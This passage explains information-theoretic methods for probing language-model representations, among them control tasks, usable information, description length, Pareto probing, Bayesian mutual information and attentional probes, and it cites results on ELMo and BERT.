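The objection is sound if the aim is to find out what a representation determines. But if we want to know how much of the work the network has done, memorised tags should be credited to the probe, because they come from the Treebank's annotators and not from ELMo. Selectivity is a crude way to separate the probe's contribution from the network's, however. A probe that can memorise random labels may not have relied on memorising the real ones, so a selectivity of 4.5 does not mean that only 4.5 points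 of accuracy reflect structure in the representation.

Control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested probing a language model through prompts instead of a separate classifier. This method reached 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that a representation can still help with the control task when labels are assigned at random. If word identity is easy to read from a vector, any label based on word identity is easier to learn.

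*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) finds that the two camps differ less than their arguments suggest. It concludes that randomising the labels, as Hewitt and Liang do, is equivalent to randomising the representations, a version of Pimentel and colleagues' control functions.

Researchers still use selectivity, but they adapt the control to the shortcut they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on representations from a model's chain of thought, its written-out reasoning. The probes predict which representations will succeed in a patching experiment, where researchers copy a representation into another run of the model. Representations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the real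 labels among representations at the same position. Probes are scored by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For all 50 probes, the score with real labels exceeded the score with shuffled labels, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone cannot explain the results.

### Usable information

Xu and colleagues measure ease of extraction by limiting the reader. They fix a *predictive family* V, the set of functions that the reader may use to turn a representation into probabilities. In probing, V is the probe family. They then define

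H_V(Y|R) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[R](Y) that any f in V can achieve,

H_V(Y) = the same quantity when f receives no input,

I_V(R→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|R).

The last quantity is *usable information*, or V-information. Xu and colleagues require the family V to satisfy a condition they call optional ignorance. If a reader in the family can give certain probabilities for one input, some reader in the family must give those same probabilities for every input. Linear probes meet this condition because they can set all their weights to zero and use only the constant terms. The condition guarantees that seeing the representation never makes the best prediction worse, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. With a suitable family of linear regressions, it equals R², the share of variance explained, multiplied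 by the variance of the property.

For usable information, the error that even the best probe in a restricted family cannot avoid is therefore part of the result, whereas someone estimating information content treats a restricted probe's error as a flaw in the measurement.

#### How processing can increase it

If the family is linear probes, the usable information is 1 bit in code (a), where the property equals the first coordinate, and 0 bits in the exclusive-or code (b). Suppose a network receives (b) and replaces the first coordinate with the exclusive-or of the first two, which a small MLP can compute. The property now equals the first coordinate, so the network has turned (b) into (a) and raised the usable information from 0 bits to 1. The information content is 1 bit both before and after. The network also loses nothing else, because the second coordinate and the exclusive-or together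 determine the original first coordinate.

Decryption does the same on a larger scale. Xu and colleagues let X be an encrypted text, t the decryption algorithm, Y a label such as the text's topic, and V a class of ordinary language-processing functions. Then

I_V(t(X)→Y) > I_V(X→Y) ≈ 0.

*Data Checklist* (2024) points out that such increases do not violate the data processing inequality, because processing makes existing information more usable without adding any. Usable information also depends on direction. Cryptography relies on functions that are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, hard to reverse. For someone limited to fast algorithms, the input of such a function holds far more usable information about the output than the output holds about the input.

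Usable information also has a practical advantage, because Xu and colleagues can bound the error of an estimate in both directions if the log-probabilities that the family can assign stay within a fixed range. For typical families the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so four times as much data halves it. A failed probe can therefore be good evidence that the family can extract almost nothing about a property, though it can't show that the information itself is nearly absent. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) cites another advantage, that the measure puts many different comparisons on one scale, in bits.

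#### Conditional probing

In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) use this theory to answer Pimentel and colleagues' argument that searching for syntax in representations is nonsensical. Hewitt and colleagues reject the argument's premise and conclude that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing". They see the choice of probe family as a hypothesis about how the network stores the property.

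They also offer a way to control for word identity without penalising memorisation. Let B be a vector that represents the word without its context. One probe receives B and the representation R side by side, and the other receives B and a string of zeros. The difference between their results estimates

I_V(R→Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,R).

Conditional probing compares a probe trained on the representation R and the baseline B together with one trained on B alone. Both probes can memorise each word's usual tag, so any gain from adding R must come from something else in R. The older method, which Pimentel and colleagues used to measure gain, trains one probe on R alone and another on B alone. Under that method, a representation that encoded only the exceptions, such as when *love* is a verb, would look worse than B, although it holds exactly what B lacks. Conditional probing also removes the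 main cause of the negative gains that Pimentel and colleagues found in six languages. A probe that has both vectors can ignore one of them, so the best probe can't do worse with R than without it.

On ELMo, the older method with linear probes gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halves the gap. The information that had become harder to extract from the second layer was mostly what the word alone reveals. In RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind as BERT, part-of-speech information seemed to decay in the later layers, but the part that the word vectors could not supply persisted into much deeper layers. Conditioning did not change the trend across layers for named entities or sentiment.

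Usable information doesn't account for how many examples it takes to find the best function in a family, because its definition assumes that function is already available. An MLP with enough hidden units can represent the arbitrary table in code (c), so for that family (c) holds 1 bit of usable information, just as (a) does. To distinguish the two, a measure has to account for how hard each code is to learn.

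### Description length

Voita and Titov account for the information in the probe by changing the setup in which Alice sends labels to Bob. In the simple version, both already have the trained probe, so the message length excludes the bits needed to send it, even if the probe has memorised the labels. In Voita and Titov's version, Bob starts with the representations but no trained probe. The *description length* is the number of bits he needs to recover all the labels, including any needed to convey the probe.

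The simplest way to send the labels without a probe is a uniform code, which takes n log₂ K bits for n labels with K possible values. The Treebank's training set has 950,028 labels and 45 tags, so the code takes about 5.2 million bits, or 5,100 kilobits of 1,024 bits each. A probe is worth sending only if it saves more bits than it takes to send the probe.

#### The variational code

Alice could send the probe's weights and then the labels:

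length = bits for the weights − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ),

where xᵢ is a representation, yᵢ is its label, and p is the probability that the probe assigns. For a neural network this is very wasteful. Voita and Titov's main probe has two hidden layers of 1,000 units and about two million weights. At 16 bits each, the weights would take 33 million bits, over six times as many as sending the labels with no probe at all.

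Most weights do not need that much precision, and the variational code exploits this. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a *prior* α, a probability distribution over possible weights. Alice then chooses a second distribution β, which is narrow for weights that must be exact and wide for weights that hardly matter. The length becomes

L_var = KL(β‖α) − average over β of Σ log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ).

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the probe, and the second is the number needed to encode the labels. A weight for which β equals α adds no bits. If both distributions are normal with the same centre and β is 100 times narrower, the weight adds about 6 bits. Training minimises the sum, so extra precision is worthwhile only if better predictions save more bits than it adds. Voita and Titov use a prior that encourages zeros, so training also removes unneeded units from the probe. Pimentel,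 Saphra and colleagues (2020) object in *Pareto Probing* that the results depend on the choice of prior.

#### The online code

The online code never sends any weights. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its random starting weights and the training procedure, and then proceed in blocks:

1. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels with the uniform code. For the Treebank that is 950 labels, at about 5.5 bits each.
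2. Both train the same probe on those labels. Since they start from the same weights and follow the same procedure, they end up with identical probes.
3. Alice uses this probe to encode the next block, which brings the total to 0.2%. The better the probe predicts the labels, the fewer bits she needs.
4. Both train a new probe on everything sent so far, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. The total roughly doubles each time, until a probe trained on half of the data encodes the other half.

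The total length is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their representations),

where tᵢ is the number of labels sent by the end of block i, and pᵢ is the probe trained on them. If a few examples are enough to reveal the pattern, the later blocks are cheap. If the probe has to see each word before it can predict the word's label, they stay expensive for longer. The online code is therefore closely related to the area under the learning curve, which plots a probe's performance against the amount of training data. Voita and Titov estimate the probe's share of the length by subtracting the cross-entropy of a probe trained on all the data.

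#### Real tags against random ones

In 2020, Voita and Titov applied both codes to ELMo, using Hewitt and Liang's data and control task. Layer 0 holds ELMo's word vectors without context, and layers 1 and 2 add context. Each cell gives the result for real tags, then for the control task.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
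| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe predicted random labels more accurately than real ones, yet both codes were much shorter for the real labels. The variational method also produced a much smaller probe for the real labels, with hidden layers of 33 and 49 units, compared with 214 and 137 for the random labels.

Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with ten probes, which had one or two hidden layers and widths from 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the control task than on the real tags for all but the two narrowest probes, which had the least capacity to memorise. Description length at that layer was shorter for the real tags with all ten probes. With the variational code, it ranged only from 159 to 163 kilobits for the real tags, but from 254 to 336 for the control task. At layers 1 and 2, every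 probe was more accurate on the real tags.

Accuracy is wrong in these eight cases only as a measure of ease, though Voita and Titov describe it simply as wrong. Layer 0 determines the random labels more completely than the real ones, because a random label depends only on the word type, whereas a context-free vector for *love* does not determine whether the word is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. Accuracy reflected this difference in information, while description length reflected the greater regularity of the real tags, since words with similar vectors tend to share a part of speech.

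However, description length depends on how much information the representation contains as well as how easy it is to extract. On average, no code can use fewer bits per label than H(Y|R), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the representation is known. A long description can therefore mean that information is missing, hard to extract, or both. Missing information partly explains why the description length for real tags nearly halves from layer 0 to layer 1, where the vectors first take account of context.

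Description length was also steadier than accuracy across training runs. With one random seed, the probe was more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2 (97.48% against 97.31%), but with another it was less accurate (97.38% against 97.48%). The description lengths of the two layers differed clearly for all five seeds.

#### Trained layers against random ones

Probes had also reached surprisingly high accuracy on networks that had never been trained. In a second experiment, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors but replaced all the weights above them with random matrices. They compared this network with the trained one on seven tasks, including part of speech, named entities and coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing).

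For part of speech at layer 1, the probe reached 97.8% accuracy on the trained network and 95.7% on the random one. The online code took 192 kilobits for the trained network and 294 for the random one, and the variational code took 209 and 273, respectively. Across seven tasks, two layers and two codes, the trained network had the shorter description in 27 of 28 comparisons. The exception was coreference at layer 2 with the variational code, where the trained network took 56.8 kilobits and the random one 54.3.

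These results are weaker evidence against accuracy than the control task provides, because the trained network also had higher accuracy in every case. The two-point gap in accuracy means that the probe made almost twice as many errors on the random network, while the online code was only about 50% longer. Unlike accuracy, description length also reflects how hard the probe is to learn. The random network's two layers are almost identical by this measure, at 294 kilobits each for part of speech, while the trained network's layers differ.

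### Description length since 2025

Recent work has mostly used the online code, which only requires training an ordinary probe repeatedly. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses it to study how language models encode gender. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) applies it to phonological features, the components that distinguish one speech sound from another. To compare languages with datasets of different sizes, the paper divides the length of the uniform code by the description length. For Voita and Titov's variational code, this ratio was about 31 at layer 0 and 60 at layer 1 on the real tags.

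*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) combines the online code with a control task to probe Chronos, a time series model. A good probe should compress the real labels, but its code for the control task's random labels should be about as long as the uniform code or longer. This test is stricter than measuring the difference in accuracy between the real and control tasks, because it holds the control result to a fixed baseline.

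*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) probes explanations instead of activations, using larger language models including Pythia 6.9B and Qwen2.5 7B. A highlight explanation scores each word or word piece in the input for its influence on the model's answer. Sun and colleagues test how well the five highest scores in a supplied passage predict whether the model answered from that passage or from memory. They measure both mutual information and description length, because mutual information does not penalise complexity and is prone to overfitting. The two measures showed similar trends. When the passage contradicted what the model had memorised, two widely used kinds of explanation, based on gradients and on attention, left about 91% of the uncertainty about which source the model used.

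## How the measures of ease disagree

Measuring ease of extraction requires choices that the definition of information content does not. A researcher has to pick a probe family and a number of labelled examples, and often a measure of the probe's complexity or a prior over its weights. These choices matter because they can change which of two representations ranks as easier to extract a property from, not just the size of the scores. Calling a property "easy" to extract therefore means little without specifying the probe family and the amount of data.

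### What counts as a simple probe

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues compared several ways to measure a probe's complexity. A linear probe's weights form a matrix W, with one row for each tag and one column for each number in the representation. The *rank* of W is the number of independent weighted sums that the probe takes from the representation. For example, a probe of rank 1 bases all its tag scores on a single sum.

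The *nuclear norm* is a smoother substitute for rank. Every matrix stretches space by certain factors along perpendicular directions, and these factors are its singular values. The rank counts the singular values that are not zero, and the nuclear norm adds them up. Training then minimises

cross-entropy + λ × (nuclear norm of W),

where a larger λ gives a simpler probe.

*Label shuffling* works for any kind of probe. Pimentel and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training set, trained the probe on them, and measured its accuracy on the same data. A probe that gets most of the shuffled labels right has a large capacity to memorise. Hewitt and Liang's control task also uses random labels, but it gives every occurrence of a word the same label and scores the probe on new sentences.

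For each representation, Pimentel and colleagues trained many probes and plotted their accuracy against complexity. A probe is *Pareto optimal* if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The Pareto optimal probes form a curve, and the area under it, the *Pareto hypervolume*, summarises probe accuracy across the range of complexity.

Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText vectors, one-hot vectors and random vectors, which are drawn once for each word type. When the probe's nuclear norm had to be very small, one-hot vectors gave the most accurate part-of-speech tags in all five languages. A word's identity is usually enough to predict its tag, and a very simple probe can't use much else. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, either fastText or one-hot vectors beat BERT at every value of the nuclear norm. They conclude that someone who cared only about simplicity would nearly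 always have to rank one-hot and even random vectors above BERT, a ranking they call nonsensical.

Part of this result may come from the nuclear norm's dependence on the scale of the representation. If the vectors are ten times larger, a probe can make the same predictions with weights a tenth of the size, so its nuclear norm falls to a tenth. The one-hot vectors had an advantage here because they were trained along with the probe, while the other representations stayed frozen. The penalty covers only the probe's matrix, so the one-hot vectors could grow without adding to it.

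The choice of complexity measure also changes the order of the representations. These are the hypervolumes for part of speech in two of the languages:

| Language and measure | BERT | fastText | One-hot | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish, nuclear norm | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Finnish, rank | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Finnish, label shuffling | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Marathi, nuclear norm | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
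| Marathi, rank | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Marathi, label shuffling | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

In Finnish, fastText leads by nuclear norm and BERT leads by rank, although both measures use linear probes on the same data. In Marathi, BERT leads on both measures but falls behind even random vectors on label shuffling, which Pimentel and colleagues applied to MLPs. Some of these gaps are only a few hundredths and could be noise.

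Pimentel and colleagues blame the tasks, because a lookup table that returns each word's most common tag already gets 86% of English tags right, which leaves little room for context to help. They therefore tried full dependency parsing, where the probe has to find which other word in the sentence each word depends on. When they measured probe complexity by label shuffling, BERT's hypervolume for English parsing was 0.57, compared with 0.40 for fastText, 0.39 for random vectors and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, though not in Marathi (0.25 against 0.27 for fastText). But when they measured complexity by the nuclear norm, one-hot vectors still did best among the simplest probes, so even on this harder task the ranking depends on how complex a probe may be.

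### Two learning curves that cross

Changing the amount of data can reverse a ranking even when the probe stays the same. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* with the parity of certain bits in a string, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. The exclusive-or in code (b) is the parity of two bits.

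Suppose the string has 20 random bits, and the reader knows that the property is the parity of some of these bits but not which ones. One representation is the raw string. The other is a noisy copy of the property, a single bit that matches it 90% of the time, and the reader knows this rate. The raw string holds 1 bit of information about the property, and the noisy copy holds 0.53 bits.

With the noisy copy, each label takes 0.47 bits to encode, however many labels came before it. With the raw string, a label takes a full bit unless the earlier labels already imply it. After 20 independent strings (none of which is a combination of the others), the reader can work out which bits determine the label, and every later label takes no bits. The table gives the expected code lengths in bits.

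| Labels seen | Next label: noisy copy | Next label: raw string | All labels so far: noisy copy | All labels so far: raw string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 9.4 | 19.1 |
| 30 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 14.1 | 20.0 |
| 50 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 23.4 | 20.0 |

The learning curves cross at 20 labels. Before that, the noisy copy is the better representation, even though it holds about half as much information. The description lengths, which add up the loss on all the labels so far, don't cross until 43 labels. With 30 labels, a researcher will therefore prefer the raw string if they measure loss on new examples, but the noisy copy if they measure description length. With a linear probe the curves never cross, because it extracts nothing from the parity of two or more bits.

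Whitney and colleagues found similar reversals in real data. On handwritten digits, they compared raw pixels, features from a network trained on photographs, and the compressed codes of an autoencoder trained on the digits. With 60 labels, the autoencoder's codes gave the lowest loss (0.70, against 0.88 for the photograph features and 1.54 for pixels). With 31,936 labels, they gave the highest (0.13, against 0.05 for the photograph features and 0.10 for pixels).

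They also repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with the same probe as Voita and Titov. With 461 labels, the description length for layer 0, which has no context, was 12% shorter than for layer 1. With 474,838 labels, layer 0's was 76% longer. Voita and Titov's finding that layer 1 has the shorter description length therefore depends on having a large dataset. A few hundred labels are enough to learn that some kinds of word tend to be nouns, but probably not to learn how ELMo encodes context.

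### Fixing the target instead of the dataset

The loss at a given number of labels is one point on the learning curve, and description length is the area under the curve up to that point. Whitney and colleagues propose that researchers instead choose a tolerance ε, the loss at which they would consider the task solved. The *ε sample complexity* is the number of labels the probe needs to reach it. The *surplus description length* is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at ε:

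surplus description length = Σᵢ max(0, Lᵢ − ε),

where Lᵢ is the expected loss at step i. The sum assumes an unlimited supply of labels, but steps with a loss below ε add nothing, so the result does not depend on the size of any dataset. If the labels run out before the probe reaches the tolerance, the method gives only a lower bound. With 461 labels and a tolerance of 0.1, it gave lower bounds for all three ELMo layers and therefore no ranking. With 474,838 labels, the surplus was 2,765 for layer 1, 7,070 for layer 2 and at least 40,883 for layer 0.

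Choosing a tolerance avoids premature conclusions, but different tolerances can give opposite rankings. In the parity example, with a tolerance of 0.5 bits, the noisy copy has no surplus and the raw string has a surplus of about 9 bits. With a tolerance of 0.1 bits, the raw string's surplus is about 18 bits, and the noisy copy's is infinite because its loss never gets that low. An engineer who knows that an object detector needs 80% accuracy has a reason to pick a particular tolerance, but someone who wants to know how well a network encodes grammar usually doesn't. For research benchmarks, Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its loss as the tolerance.

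*Excess description length* removes the need to choose a tolerance. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define it as

excess description length = online code length − n × (final loss on test data),

where n is the number of training labels. It can't exceed the surplus over the best achievable loss, and the two are equal when training reaches that loss. A researcher can compute it from ordinary training records. In the parity example, it is close to zero for the raw string after 10 labels, because the reader still cannot predict new ones. After 50 labels it is 20 bits, which is exactly what it takes to single out one of the 2²⁰ possible sets of bits. For the noisy copy it is always zero, because the reader knew everything useful at the start. A value near zero can therefore mean either that the reader learned nothing or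 that it had nothing to learn.

Donoway and colleagues designed the measure for fine-tuning, where developers train an existing language model further on examples of a task. They want to distinguish training that elicits an ability the model already has from training that teaches a new one. As the dataset grows, they expect the excess per example to fall steadily when the ability already exists, and to rise at first when it is new. If labels are drawn at random for each example, the excess should be about zero however long training lasts, because memorising those labels doesn't help the model on test data.

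The result depends on the training algorithm. For example, a higher learning rate may lower the final loss but worsen predictions during training. Donoway and colleagues defend this dependence, arguing that algorithms differ in how efficiently they learn. In probing, the optimiser is therefore part of the reader too. Donoway and colleagues also caution that the result is not a measure of semantic information, because a model can improve its predictions by understanding a task or by exploiting superficial patterns.

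### Bayesian mutual information

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, define ease by how much a reader gains from a representation after a given number of examples. Their reader is a *Bayesian agent*, which starts with a prior over the probe's weights and updates it on a dataset d of N labelled examples. *Bayesian mutual information* is

I_θ(R→Y | d) = H_θ(Y | d) − H_θ(Y | R, d).

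Both terms on the right are cross-entropies. In the first, the agent predicts from the label frequencies alone, and in the second it also has access to the representation.

Ordinary mutual information depends only on the true probabilities, so collecting more examples cannot change it. Bayesian mutual information depends on what an agent has learned about those probabilities, so more data can raise it. Processing can raise both Bayesian mutual information and usable information.

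Bayesian mutual information can also be negative. Suppose two fair coins are independent, but the agent believes they match two times out of three. Before it sees the second coin, its average log loss in predicting the first is 1 bit. After it sees the second coin, it gives a match a probability of 2/3 and a mismatch 1/3. Each happens half the time, so its average loss rises to 1.08 bits. The Bayesian mutual information is −0.08 bits because seeing the second coin made the agent's predictions worse on average.

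High-dimensional representations can have the same effect when examples are scarce. Some combination of a representation's hundreds of numbers will separate a handful of training words by chance. A weak prior does little to stop the agent from relying on that combination, and the agent then makes confident mistakes on new words.

Pimentel and Cotterell measured learning curves for part of speech and dependency labels in Basque, English, Marathi and Turkish, using from one example to a whole treebank. For dependency labels in English, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT scored below zero when data was scarce, while fastText scored above zero. The three contextual models recovered with more data. For part of speech, random word vectors started far behind fastText but slowly approached it, most clearly in English. This fits the theory, because both kinds of vector identify the word. ALBERT was the easiest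 to read in English, and multilingual BERT was roughly level with fastText in the other three languages.

Some of the negative scores may come from the way Pimentel and Cotterell approximated the agent. A true Bayesian agent averages its predictions over all plausible weights, which makes those predictions less confident when data is scarce. Pimentel and Cotterell used only the most probable weights, which tends to give more confident predictions.

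#### Why some measures grow without limit

Description length averages at least H(Y|R) bits per label, so if the representation leaves any uncertainty about the label, doubling the number of labels roughly doubles the description length.

Pimentel and Cotterell show that the surplus over this remaining uncertainty is unbounded when the probe's weights are continuous, contrary to Whitney and colleagues' claim that it is bounded. The surplus equals the information that the dataset gives the agent about the weights, which keeps growing because more data determines each weight to more decimal places. In a well-behaved model with p weights, the extra loss at step i is about p/(2i) nats. These losses add up without limit, but only as fast as the logarithm of the number of labels. Setting a tolerance above the loss that the probe eventually reaches keeps the surplus finite, because the loss curve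 stays below the tolerance after some point. The surplus is also finite in the parity example, where the reader has only 20 yes-or-no facts to learn.

Bayesian mutual information converges because it measures the gain per label at one point on the learning curve, without summing over earlier labels. Pimentel and Cotterell consider it a better measure for this reason. However, the growth of description length is harmless when comparing two representations on the same number of labels, and dividing description length by that number makes it converge too.

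### Letting each representation have its best probe

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, object to comparing representations through any single probe. They treat each pair of representation and probe as one model and ask how good its *inductive bias* is, meaning how strongly it favours the right patterns before seeing any labels. They measure this by the *Bayesian evidence*:

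evidence = average, over probes drawn from the prior, of the probability that the probe gives to all the labels together.

A prior that allows only very simple probes gives the labels a low probability because none of its probes fit them. A prior over very flexible probes also gives them a low probability, because only a small share of its probes fit. For each representation, Immer and colleagues keep the kind of probe with the highest evidence, which is the probability its prior gives the labels.

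The negative logarithm of the evidence is the description length of the labels under an online code whose decoder updates its predictions by Bayes' rule after every label. This follows from the chain rule of probability, by which the probability of all the labels is the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, and so on. The new element is that BERT and fastText can use different probes.

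Across 28 tasks, random vectors never had higher evidence than pretrained ones. FastText beat BERT on verb tense and on every word-level task in Turkish, which builds words with long chains of suffixes. Immer and colleagues suggest that fastText does well there because it represents words through their parts. BERT was better for dependency labels in all six languages, and for grammatical case in every language except Turkish. So an unsuitable measure of complexity doesn't fully explain fastText's good results in *Pareto Probing*.

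Linear probes seldom had the highest evidence on tasks about words or pairs of words. They could also be too complex, so a linear probe is not necessarily a simple one. A linear probe on BERT overfitted German grammatical tasks unless a penalty kept its weights small, and the best linear probes for English part of speech set many of their weights close to zero.

Immer and colleagues still had to choose which probes to consider, and they used ones with zero, one or two hidden layers of 100 units. The evidence, like description length, also depends on the number of labels. *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* (2023) addresses part of this problem by letting the online code change probes as the data grows, so that a small probe can encode the early labels and a larger one the later labels. Each representation then gets a suitable probe at every dataset size, though only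 from the researcher's list.

### How much of the gap comes from the test data

One argument for description length was that it separated trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy did. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, attribute much of this problem with accuracy to the test data. They examined 17 common probing datasets and found that many test items also appear in the training data, where a probe can memorise their labels. They estimate that a probe could answer 97% of the part-of-speech test items in the Penn Treebank correctly by memorisation. The true share may be lower. They estimate 90% for another English treebank, but the lookup table in *Pareto Probing* got only 86% of the tags in that treebank right.

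They then removed these items and tested ordinary probes on BERT and on a copy of BERT with random weights. With an MLP on the Penn Treebank, accuracy fell from about 97% to 84% for the trained network, and from about 83% to 49% for the random one. For named entities in the OntoNotes dataset, a linear probe got 88% of the remaining items right on trained BERT and 36% on random BERT. Filtering did not clearly separate the two networks on every task. A linear probe predicting whether two words in the Penn Treebank were grammatically linked scored 64% on the trained network and 63% on the random one.

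These results show that memorisation makes random networks look better than they are. They explain Voita and Titov's results less well, because the two studies used different random networks. Voita and Titov randomised only the layers above ELMo's trained word vectors, while Ray Choudhury and Kalra randomised everything. Ray Choudhury and Kalra's probes already separated the trained and random networks by about 14 points before any filtering, whereas Voita and Titov's gap for part of speech was about two points.

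Ray Choudhury and Kalra also argue from theory that description length may add nothing. In a standard approximation, describing a model with p weights takes about (p/2) log₂ n bits for n labels, whatever the representation. If so, describing the probe takes the same number of bits for trained and random networks, and only the quality of its predictions can differ.

The approximation fails badly for these probes. A linear probe with 1,024 inputs and 45 tags has 46,080 weights. With the Treebank's 950,028 labels, the formula gives about 457,500 bits (447 kilobits of 1,024 bits each) for describing the weights. Voita and Titov's much larger probe needed only 85 to 96 kilobits on ELMo's first layer, including the labels. Ray Choudhury and Kalra limit their conclusion to large datasets and say they do not mean it as a general criticism of description length. Their finding about repeated items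 is more useful because it applies to any measure that uses the same test data.

### Where ease meets information content

Pimentel and Cotterell's framework connects ease of extraction to information content through two limits. As the number of examples grows, Bayesian mutual information converges to usable information for the agent's probe family. If the family is also rich enough to contain the true probabilities of the labels, this limit equals the mutual information:

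Bayesian mutual information → usable information (unlimited data) = mutual information (rich enough family).

The proof also assumes, among other conditions, that there is a single best setting of the weights. An MLP doesn't have one, because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the predictions. The theorem is therefore a useful guide for MLPs but isn't guaranteed to hold. In practice, training also has to find the best probe.

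This connection explains why each camp could be right about the quantity it studies. Information content is the height the learning curve reaches with unlimited data and an unrestricted probe. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues' theorem implies that, for representations that keep all sentences distinct, every curve ends at the same height, the information in the sentence itself. Networks can then differ only in how quickly a probe reaches that height, so Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues' 2020 argument that probing for information content is pointless is also a reason to study the rest of the curve.

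The limit does not determine which part of the curve to study, or which prior, probe family and training algorithm should produce it. But these choices don't make every comparison arbitrary. If one representation has lower loss than another at every dataset size, for a given probe and training algorithm, it also has a shorter description length, and no choice of tolerance can make it rank worse by surplus description length or sample complexity. In Whitney and colleagues' results, ELMo's layer 1 had lower loss and a shorter description length than layer 2, both with 461 labels and with 474,838. That ranking is much safer than the one between layers 0 and 1, which depends on the number of labels.

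When the curves do cross, the amount of labeled data a researcher can get sometimes determines which measure to use. Whitney and colleagues accept that someone who will only ever have one fixed dataset can reasonably compare losses on it, and that mutual information may be the right measure for someone with unlimited free labels. A claim about how the network itself works isn't tied to any amount of data, so it needs some other reason for choosing one probe over another.

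## The case for taking the model itself as the reader

The network itself gives a reason to choose one probe over another, because its later layers already read the representations inside it. Layer 8, for example, takes layer 7's vectors as input. A researcher who wants to explain the network's behaviour needs to know what layer 8 and the layers after it can extract from those vectors. Those layers may be unable to extract a property that only a very deep probe can recover, and they may easily extract one that a linear probe misses.

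Later layers have fixed limits, set by their size and operations, which anyone can look up in the code. On this view, those limits should determine the probe family, rather than conventions such as linearity. Alain and Bengio's case for linear probes applies this reasoning to the last layer. Extending it to the rest of the network means matching the probe at each layer to the part of the model that reads that layer.

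### Copying a component's architecture

In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose that a probe should measure how much information a component of the model could use, and should therefore have the same architecture as that component. To measure this usable information, they define the probe family as every function the component could compute with some setting of its weights. This means using a linear probe for a linear last layer, and measuring information content for a component flexible enough to extract everything.

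They applied the principle to syntax in BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT. In these models, only the *attention heads* combine information from different words, so any use of the grammatical links between words has to involve them. A head computes a weight for each pair of words, which sets how much information passes between them. If words i and j have vectors rᵢ and rⱼ, the head computes

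αᵢⱼ = (K rᵢ)ᵀ(Q rⱼ),

wᵢⱼ = exp(αᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(αᵢₖ),

where K and Q are matrices that the model learns in training, and k runs over all the words in the sentence. The second line makes the weights for each word i positive and makes them add up to 1.

The *attentional probe* uses the same formulas to predict a sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on:

1. Freeze the model and take the vectors that one layer produces for the sentence.
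2. Give the probe its own K and Q, of the same size as the model's but filled with random numbers, and compute a weight for every pair of words.
3. Score each possible tree by multiplying the weights of its links, and divide by the total score of all possible trees to get its probability.
4. Train K and Q to raise the probability of the tree in the treebank.

If the correct tree scores 0.06 and all the trees together score 0.08, the correct tree has a probability of 0.75 and a loss of 0.42 bits. A ten-word sentence has a billion possible trees, so Pimentel and colleagues use the matrix–tree theorem to compute the total score without listing them.

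An English sentence carries an estimated 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree on average. The attentional probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, which is 82% to 90% of that total. It extracted the most from the middle layers. Results were similar for multilingual BERT in Basque, Tamil and Turkish, but not for an untrained network with BERT's architecture.

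Some earlier syntax probes in effect required K and Q to be equal, which makes αᵢⱼ the same as αⱼᵢ. With this restriction, the best result for English was 23 bits. A real head has no such restriction, so these probes underestimated what it could read by about 5 bits.

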